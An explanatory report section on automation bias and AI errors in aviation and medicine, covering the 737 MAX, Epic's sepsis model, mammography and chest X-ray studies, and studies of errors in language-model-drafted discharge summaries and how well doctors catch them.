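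Counting the times that a safety system intervened does not solve the problem either, because many aircraft that get close enough to trigger a TCAS order would have missed each other anyway. Comparing similar flights with and without the system, or replaying real events in a simulator, would give a better estimate. The FAA replayed the Überlingen collision in a simulator and found that the radar's normal conflict alert, which was switched off for maintenance, would have warned the controller early enough to keep the aircraft apart.

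The accidents give mixed evidence about whether less automation would have helped. At Überlingen, the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. At San Francisco, the aircraft had a protection that the crew needed, but it did not work in hold mode. The 737 MAX is the clearest case against the automation, because the aircraft was still flyable after the false sensor reading, and MCAS responded to that reading by putting it into a dive.

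We know about many of the errors that automation catches only because a pilot chose to report them. Rosenkrans describes one from February 2007, when the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. Light turbulence hid the change from both pilots. After the aircraft had risen 250 feet, an automatic altitude alert sounded, and the first officer disconnected the autopilot and flew back down.

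## 2018–2025: Machine-learning risk scores and image readers in hospitals

Much of the software that hospitals adopted from about 2018 was harder to predict than the 737 MAX's trim system, which followed fixed rules. Developers trained it on thousands of past cases instead of writing rules, and it learned patterns that separated patients with a disease from those without it. Its output was a score, a probability or a classification, such as a sepsis score of 7 or a 62% chance of pneumonia.

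A nurse who doubts a conventional dose alert can look up the dose limit that triggered it, but a learned score may combine dozens of measurements using weights that the vendor keeps secret. Most programs that read X-rays use deep learning, which extracts features from the image without anyone defining them, so even the developers usually can't explain a particular result.

Users often don't know what the program learned to predict, either. Sánchez describes a commercial program that selected American patients for extra care. Its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. When a simulation used a direct measure of illness instead, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted spending accurately,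 but a doctor who took its score as a measure of need would have misunderstood it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn staff about it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had evaluated it.

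In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. The model produced an alert, meaning a score of 6 or more, in 18% of admissions, but it caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 admissions, these percentages give roughly the following results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
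| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. (Dividing 23 by 180 gives nearly 13% because the table uses rounded figures.)

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb et al., 2026) describes a typical situation in which an alert for possible sepsis pages a nurse at 2 a.m. The patient has no fever and seems well, and this is the third sepsis alert of the shift. If the nurse takes the alert as a diagnosis, the patient may get unnecessary antibiotics. Dismissing it as noise would be right about seven times in eight, but dangerous the eighth time. At Michigan, an alert meant that the chance of sepsis was about 12% instead of the usual 7%, which could justify another look at the patient but not much more.

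The absence of an alert is easier to misread. Of the 820 patients without one, 47 had sepsis, a little under 6%. That is only about one percentage point lower than the rate among all patients, and those 47 made up two-thirds of all the patients with sepsis. A nurse who knew that the software checked every patient four times an hour could easily find the lack of an alert much more reassuring than these figures justify.

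The alerts also added little to what the staff already knew. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about 5 per 1,000 admissions. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 alerts to find one such patient, perhaps partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the score can rise. A nurse may then take the alert as independent support for the doctor's suspicion, much as the nurse in the Septra case trusted the barcode scanner.

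Epic disputed the study, arguing that a higher alert threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses better (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The model's main weakness was that it ranked patients poorly, which no choice of threshold can make up for. Ranking is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

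The two sides also identified sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objected that it relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

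Clinicians had used the model for years without recognising how poorly it performed. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well the scores work across a population. A doctor may remember a false alert, but a patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks like any other patient with sepsis.

### A better model and the same number on different wards

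Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals could train on their own patients. The first had used one fixed formula everywhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues, some of whom had also tested the first version, tested the second on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites, and it did better at all four.

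To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis who get no alert | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
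| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A score of 20 would therefore set off an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. At the same sensitivity, Michigan would get about 190 alerts per 1,000 patients and MetroHealth about 50. A nurse who moved between these hospitals would see the same software but have to relearn what its scores meant.

The last two columns don't rise together, because the positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is:

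*positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))*

Here *s* is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, *p* is the share of patients who have sepsis, and *f* is the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert. MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate (*f*), at 4%, compared with 12% at Oregon. Its alerts were still less reliable than Oregon's because so few of its patients had sepsis.

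Wong and colleagues calculated that even with the better model, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make any single alert more likely to be correct.

Epic also advised hospitals not to rely on the new version's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count was not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. During that hour, the lack of an alert gives no information about the patient, but the screen may look the same as it does later, when the model is working normally.

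Wong and colleagues could count only the sepsis that clinicians eventually treated, because their definition required a culture and antibiotics. An alert could also have been counted as correct because it prompted a doctor to order both, although sepsis rates did not change after the new version came into use. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

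### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

A sepsis alert prompts someone to examine the patient, whereas an image reader classifies the same picture the radiologist is about to classify, so its output is closer to a finished answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues tested how far a wrong answer would sway radiologists.

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating used to help decide what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system showed a suggested category with each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

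| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average and still got more than half of these cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch called the effect on the most experienced readers surprising.

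The system was a simulation, and the researchers chose its errors. A real program would make mistakes less often than 12 times in 40, and its mistakes might occur mostly on images that people also find hard. The readings also did not affect any patient's care. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment could not show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 images without one. The figures are good evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, but they don't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

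The results also don't show that the readers trusted the system too much overall. The system was right in 70% of the last 40 cases. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have rated only about 62% of those cases correctly, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. They followed many of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones. They had trouble telling the two apart, and changing how much they trusted the system would not have fixed that.

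Other experiments have tested different kinds of AI error. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Alberdi and colleagues found much the same with the older mammography prompts of 2004. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both conditions. Experience seems to protect readers more against a false mark, which they can inspect, than against a missing mark or a wrong rating, although all of these studies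 were small.

### Do explanations help people notice?

Regulators and developers hoped that clinicians would catch more errors if they could see how the program reached its result. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the result. If the program diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights a shoulder, the doctor should doubt the diagnosis.

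Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had biased to make consistent errors. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not.

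Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 points, or by about 9 with explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations therefore did little to protect clinicians from the biased model's errors.

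A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a program's prediction, but not how the program interpreted them. A doctor would expect a bright patch over the lungs if the program had correctly diagnosed pneumonia, but the same patch could appear if it had mistaken fluid for infection. Jabbour pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Sánchez adds that most heatmaps are approximations that a second program calculates after the prediction. Different methods can produce contradictory maps for the same image, so a plausible map may increase trust without helping anyone find an error.

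In some studies, explanations add little to doctors' accuracy even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. The further rise to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap was not statistically significant. Dratsch's simulated system also displayed a heatmap, and many of its users still followed its wrong suggestions.

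Dratsch proposed showing users how confident the system is. This is more directly useful than a heatmap because it helps users see which outputs to doubt. But it works only if they know how to combine the program's probability with their own judgement, which radiologists find difficult.

### Good advice that radiologists underuse

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether a radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities for the conditions being assessed, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the history. The researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard of comparison, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

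The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. The researchers calculated that a perfect combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own reading would be more accurate than 86% of them. Yet giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Giving them the clinical history did improve their accuracy slightly.

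Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes. The first was underweighting the AI, which they call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. On a scale where 1 means full weight, they estimated that the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. At that weight, when an AI finding should multiply the odds of a disease by 10, a radiologist multiplies them by only about 1.8 (10 to the power of 0.26).

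The second mistake was treating the AI's evidence as separate from their own. A simple example with odds shows why this matters. Suppose that 1 patient in 10 has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The rule for updating odds is

*new odds = old odds × how many times more common the evidence is in people with the disease*

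The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the image, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with the disease. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI flagged the image only because of the same shadow, the probability is still 31%. By counting the shadow twice, the radiologist may recommend treatment for a patient who probably doesn't need it.

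Underweighting the AI would partly hide this error. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist would multiply the second time by about 1.4 instead of 4 and end up at 39%, which is still too high. The same low weight would also lead the radiologist to make too little use of the AI's evidence when the AI had detected something the radiologist had overlooked.

Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist thinks the shadow makes the disease 50% likely, and the AI, after analysing the same X-ray, gives 30%. Since only 10% of patients have the disease, 30% looks like evidence in favour of it, and the radiologist's estimate goes up. But the AI's figure already accounts for the shadow and is still lower than the radiologist's, so the estimate should probably come down. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a probability between 20%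 and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

In theory, extra information can never hurt a person who uses it correctly, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that it can hurt someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's output. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, their best policy would send only about half the cases they analysed to a radiologist, usually without the AI's output. This conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. The participants had seen only 50 practice examples with the AI's output, and a radiologist who used one system for years and learned the outcomes might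 combine the evidence better. A later analysis of the same data found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more from the AI, which suggests that feedback could help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that participants gave too little weight to AI advice, and compared its experiment with the radiologists' data.

Radiologists' habits change as they use AI, but it is hard to tell whether they improve. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs during their normal work. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. This could mean that they had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking it. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Later scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they diagnosed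 a clot after a negative AI result than when they rejected a positive one.

### What radiology can take from the 737 MAX

Two radiologists at UCSF, John Mongan and Marc Kohli, wrote a commentary on what their field should learn from the two MAX accidents, which HealthExec summarises in *2 plane crashes, 5 warning points for AI-eager radiology*. Their most important warning is that a failing AI system can be worse than no system at all. If a hospital's AI stops working properly, its radiologists may not go back to reading as they did before. MCAS did not leave the pilots with an ordinary 737 when its sensor failed, and the British screening readers did much worse when the AI missed a cancer than they did unaided.

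Mongan and Kohli also argue that hospitals should test the whole installation, including the connections that bring images and data to the program, and should have the software check its inputs against other available information. MCAS used one sensor although the aircraft had two. A sepsis model that produces a score without a blood count has a similar weakness. Mongan and Kohli want staff to know, as the Lion Air crew did not, that a system exists and how it is likely to fail. They also doubt that regulation alone is enough, particularly when regulators delegate part of the review to people with a conflict of interest.

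The comparison is weaker when it comes to who acts. Mongan and Kohli call MCAS a closed-loop system, because it acted without anyone's approval, and warn that such systems "cannot be ignored and must be inactivated to avoid consequences". Most radiology AI only advises, so a radiologist who distrusts it can carry on without it. Programs that reorder a radiologist's list of waiting scans fall in between. Moving one patient's scan to the top pushes the others down, and nobody has to approve the change. A patient whose urgent scan the program wrongly judged routine may wait longer.

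People also discover errors faster in aircraft than in clinics. The Lion Air captain could feel the nose drop and correct it within seconds. A radiologist who misses a small cancer may learn of it a year later or never, so nothing immediately prompts a correction. A crash also leads to an investigation, with recordings of what the machine and the crew did, whereas the Epic model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan without any single event that would have prompted one.

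Aircraft of one type also behave in nearly the same way wherever they fly, so one software change could correct MCAS across the whole fleet. The sepsis model's accuracy, however, depended on each hospital's patients and on how quickly its laboratory returned a blood count, so a safety test in Cleveland is weak evidence that the model is safe in Michigan. Checking a learned model against its design would not remove this problem, because much of its behaviour comes from the data.

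Aviation's experience with pilots' skills may carry over better. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a commentary drawing on clinicians and aviation experts, recommends that doctors treat AI as a "digital copilot" rather than an autopilot. It also proposes training with realistic scenarios and a minimum amount of practice without AI, much as the NTSB urged Asiana to let its pilots fly manually more often.

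There is some evidence that doctors need such practice. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, and other things may have changed, so the drop could have causes other than lost skill.

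### Trials in which image reading improved

The best evidence on whether AI's benefits outweigh the errors it causes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

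Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and had a 44% lower reading workload. Finding more cancers is not a clear improvement if the AI also leads readers to miss dangerous ones, so the researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These include cancers that were visible on the mammogram but both the AI and the radiologist overlooked.

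The final results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make a substantial increase in missed cancers unlikely. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers detected with AI would never have caused harm. It also tested only one AI system, in one country's screening programme.

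These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. Some readers in MASAI may well have followed wrong advice, but the AI was wrong much less often than the simulated system, and it helped readers find more cancers than it led them to miss. Besides giving a second opinion on every image, the AI directed the radiologists' time towards the women at highest risk, which the simulated system did not. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend using AI to decide how to divide the work, but they would let it decide some cases alone, whereas at least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI.

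Earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy had also found a benefit. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't, mostly because they found more small ones. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because it points to a spot that the doctor can look at and check. A sepsis score gives the nurse no such spot to look at, so checking it means examining the patient again.

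## 2022–2026: Language models that write and summarise medical records

Since about 2023, large language models, which are AI models that produce text, may have written parts of patients' records. A doctor who doubts a sentence in a record has to find out where it came from, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a mammogram can look at that part of the image. Hospitals use these models for two main kinds of record. A summary tool drafts an account of a hospital stay from the notes staff wrote during it. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Both save doctors from writing from scratch. A discharge summary, which explains a hospital stay to whoever treats the patient next, takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026).

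### How a drafting error becomes a fact

To produce a draft, a scribe first turns speech into a transcript, while a summary tool starts from existing notes. The model leaves out most of this material and expands the rest into full sentences, which can mean spelling out an abbreviation or supplying a reason that the notes only imply. A clinician edits and signs the draft, and other people then treat it as a record of what happened. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Raghu Subramanian and Rosner) lists family doctors, nursing-home clinicians, specialists and, increasingly, patients among its readers. Most of these readers were not present for the events the record describes, and they may never see the original notes.

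Suppose a heart specialist writes "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A language model summarising the record expands it to "multiple sclerosis", and a tired doctor signs the summary. Six months later, the patient tells a family doctor about a numb hand. The family doctor sees multiple sclerosis in the record, assumes it explains the numbness and doesn't look for another cause. The error has reached the family doctor without anyone ignoring a warning or misreading a screen.

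Summarising a long hospital stay can involve more steps. An early tool at New York University (NYU) used one model to summarise each note of more than 500 characters. A stronger model combined those summaries into daily ones, and then into lists of what had changed from day to day, before the tool wrote the account of the stay. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* that these summaries of summaries frequently put events in the wrong order. The tool worked this way because the models of 2023 could not take in all the notes at once. Newer models have made these steps unnecessary.

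A draft can contain at least five kinds of error. The examples of invention, omission and lost negation below come from a test in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2024). The other two examples are hypothetical.

| Error | In the notes or the consultation | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | No mention of specialist appointments | Follow-up with rheumatology and neurology |
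| Omission | Concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol) | Nothing about an overdose |
| Wrong attribution | A patient's remark that her father had a stroke at 50 | A stroke at 50 in the patient's own history |
| Lost negation | A negative result on eye-movement tests that help to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem | A positive result |
| Wrong expansion | "RA", meaning that the patient was breathing room air | Rheumatoid arthritis |

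A draft can also attribute an event to the wrong cause. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a draft in which the stated reason for increasing a patient's diabetes medicine was "worsening control". In fact, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose well, and the blood test that measures control had not yet been done. The dose in the draft was right, but a later reader would think the disease was getting worse.

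Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A doctor can look up an appointment mentioned in the draft, but an omission leaves nothing to look up, as with the legal authority missing from a lawyer's draft in the first section. A wrong expansion is easy to miss because it has a source in the notes and appears where the right word should be. Small changes of degree are just as easy to miss. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries, and one of them found a heart valve problem described as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the notes. That error could lead a doctor to consider an operation too early.

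### The first error counts

Two groups at UCSF made some of the earliest careful counts of these models' errors. Williams and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits and told them not to add anything. Emergency doctors then compared every section of each summary with the original note. GPT-4 produced 33 summaries with no errors, and GPT-3.5 produced 10. Among GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained an inaccuracy, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically important.

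The 42% figure overstates the danger, partly because UCSF had removed identifying details from the notes and in 15 cases GPT-4 guessed at a missing detail. Many other inventions were standard advice about follow-up or when to come back, which was often appropriate even though the doctor hadn't written it. Without these two groups, 47% of the summaries would have been free of errors. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), also rated the errors' potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The average error scored 0.57, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more.

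That test had no human summaries for comparison. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo with those by the patients' own doctors for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Twenty-two physicians reviewed the summaries without knowing which were GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Average per summary | Language model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
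| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inventions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers liked the model's summaries as much as the physicians'. They found the model's more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. Both contained about the same number of apparent inventions, though some of the physicians' may have been true facts that they knew but nobody had written down. The model's typical error was no more dangerous than a physician's, but the model made 60% more errors, which probably explains why its summaries as a whole had a higher harm rating. Both ratings were below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience.

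These figures describe unedited drafts from models that are now several generations old. In terms of the formula in the first section, the UCSF groups measured how often the AI was wrong, but not how many of its errors a doctor would miss.

### What editing left behind at NYU

Small and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They used 100 hospital stays from December 2023, each with one account written by the patient's doctors and another drafted by the NYU tool. Ten doctors in training edited both without knowing who or what had written them. To imitate a busy ward, the researchers allowed them ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. Eight experienced hospital doctors then compared the edited versions.

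The editors changed 31.5% of the average AI draft and 44.8% of the average physician's text. The edited AI drafts were more complete, but the editors left more errors in them. In 200 comparisons for false statements, the reviewers preferred the edited physician text 52 times and the edited AI draft 19 times, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the reviewers traced many of them to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

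Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the experiment can't show whether the AI drafts had more errors to begin with or the editors checked them less closely because the drafts read well. Small favours the second explanation and described it to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review as automation bias, warning that the AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct" (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*).

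NYU responded by linking every fact in a draft to the note it came from. This makes invented facts easy to spot, since no note supports them. The links help less when the model expands an abbreviation wrongly, because they lead back to the same ambiguous abbreviation. They don't help with omissions, because there is no sentence to link.

### The Stanford pilot

By 2025 the drafts had improved. From August to mid-October that year, Stanford Health Care tested an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, on one hospital unit. Every night, the agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new summary of each patient's stay and emailed it to the doctor. Eleven doctors took part, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

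The doctors used the agent's text for 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%. They commented on 100 of its unedited summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented information in 2. They judged 88 to have no potential for harm and one to be likely to cause moderate harm. According to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*, independent reviewers later decided that this summary posed no risk either.

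The doctors' average burnout score also fell, from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Time savings don't seem to be the reason. The doctors believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of about three minutes at best, which could be due to chance. A small randomised trial with simulated patients at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, also found little time saved. The 17 doctors who finished it wrote discharge summaries about a minute faster with AI drafts, which could also be due to chance, and took longer to write referral letters. Correcting a text may be less tiring than writing one, which could explain the lower burnout scores.

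The Stanford results are encouraging, but the safety figures include only problems that doctors noticed and reported, so they leave out any omissions the doctors missed. Doctors commented on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, which may well have been worse. Because the pilot had no control group, the lower burnout scores could partly reflect a quieter season or the pleasure of trying something new.

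Invented facts seem to have become rarer than omissions. The physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also complained more often of missing or confusing information than of invented facts. But progress has been uneven. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a tool built into hospital records. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and did not use the vast majority of the patient's record.

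### The paediatric emergency trial

Unlike these studies, a randomised trial released in October 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), followed particular errors from the draft into the signed record. Researchers in one paediatric emergency department assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff assembled one kind from standard templates, as usual. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a doctor reviewed it. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

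The trial's main outcome was families' understanding, measured by how closely what they remembered at follow-up agreed with the record. Understanding did not improve, with a difference between the groups of −0.01 and a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.10, so a large effect in either direction is very unlikely.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The researchers tracked two kinds of error through this review:

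| Error in the AI drafts | Found in the drafts | Corrected by doctors | Left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions with no support in the notes | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The same doctors, reviewing the same drafts, caught most of the additions but missed most of the abbreviation errors. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each error is treated as independent, doctors probably correct between 61% and 93% of additions and between 13% and 48% of abbreviation errors. The errors weren't entirely independent, since one doctor may have missed several, so the real ranges are somewhat wider.

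Yesil thinks that extra claims stand out, while a plausible but wrong expansion of an abbreviation does not. The doctor's own knowledge may make the wrong expansion even harder to notice. A doctor who has just examined a child knows what the abbreviation in the notes meant, and can read the expanded version as if it said that. The UCSF pharmacist who saw "160" and took it for the dose he had asked for made much the same mistake. Doctors notice an invented symptom because it conflicts with their memory of the child.

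Even so, the reviewers rated no discrepancy as seriously consequential in either group's final records, which other physicians would use. Supporters of AI drafting can fairly say that the 20 errors left in the records did no serious damage and that conventional documents also contain errors. Yesil concludes instead that a clinician's signature does not prove that a record is safe.

Both are partly right. Finding no serious errors in 58 AI-drafted records is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 5% of such records contained a serious error, a sample of that size would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of containing none. The patients were also children well enough to go home, and a wrong abbreviation could matter much more for an 80-year-old with six diagnoses and a dozen drugs. The trial took place at a single hospital, left 36 of the randomised children out of the analysis and did not follow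 patients' long-term health. It gives good evidence that review filters some kinds of error far better than others, but only limited evidence about how dangerous the remaining errors are.

The share of errors the person fails to catch, used in the first section's formula, therefore depends on the type of error. It was 18% for additions and 73% for abbreviations. A newer model that invented nothing but still misread abbreviations would make fewer errors, but doctors would miss a larger share of them.

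### Why counting edits does not measure safety

Hospitals can count edits automatically, so they are tempted to use the count as a safety check. What they need to know is

*errors left in the record = errors in the draft − errors corrected + errors added while editing*

If one doctor corrects both errors in a draft and another corrects two of the ten errors in a different draft, the software records two corrections for each doctor, even though the second record still has eight errors.

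People also interpret the count in whichever way suits them. Small and colleagues took a low share of edited text as a sign that the AI drafts were good. In the paediatric trial, a hospital manager could have taken the high share of edited drafts (83%) as a sign that doctors were checking carefully. Approval rates have the same weakness. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports on 1,294 hospital stays. GPT-4o-mini drafted the summaries for half of them, and a clinician had to review each draft before signing it. If clinicians approve most drafts with few changes, the drafts may be good, or they may contain errors that are hard to see.

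Small and colleagues measured editing by Levenshtein distance, the usual method, which counts the fewest characters someone has to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "chest pain" back to "no chest pain" means adding three characters, including the space. The NYU editors changed an average of 617 characters in each AI draft, so restoring a lost negation would make up about 0.5% of a typical edit, while turning a paragraph into a list could make up most of it.

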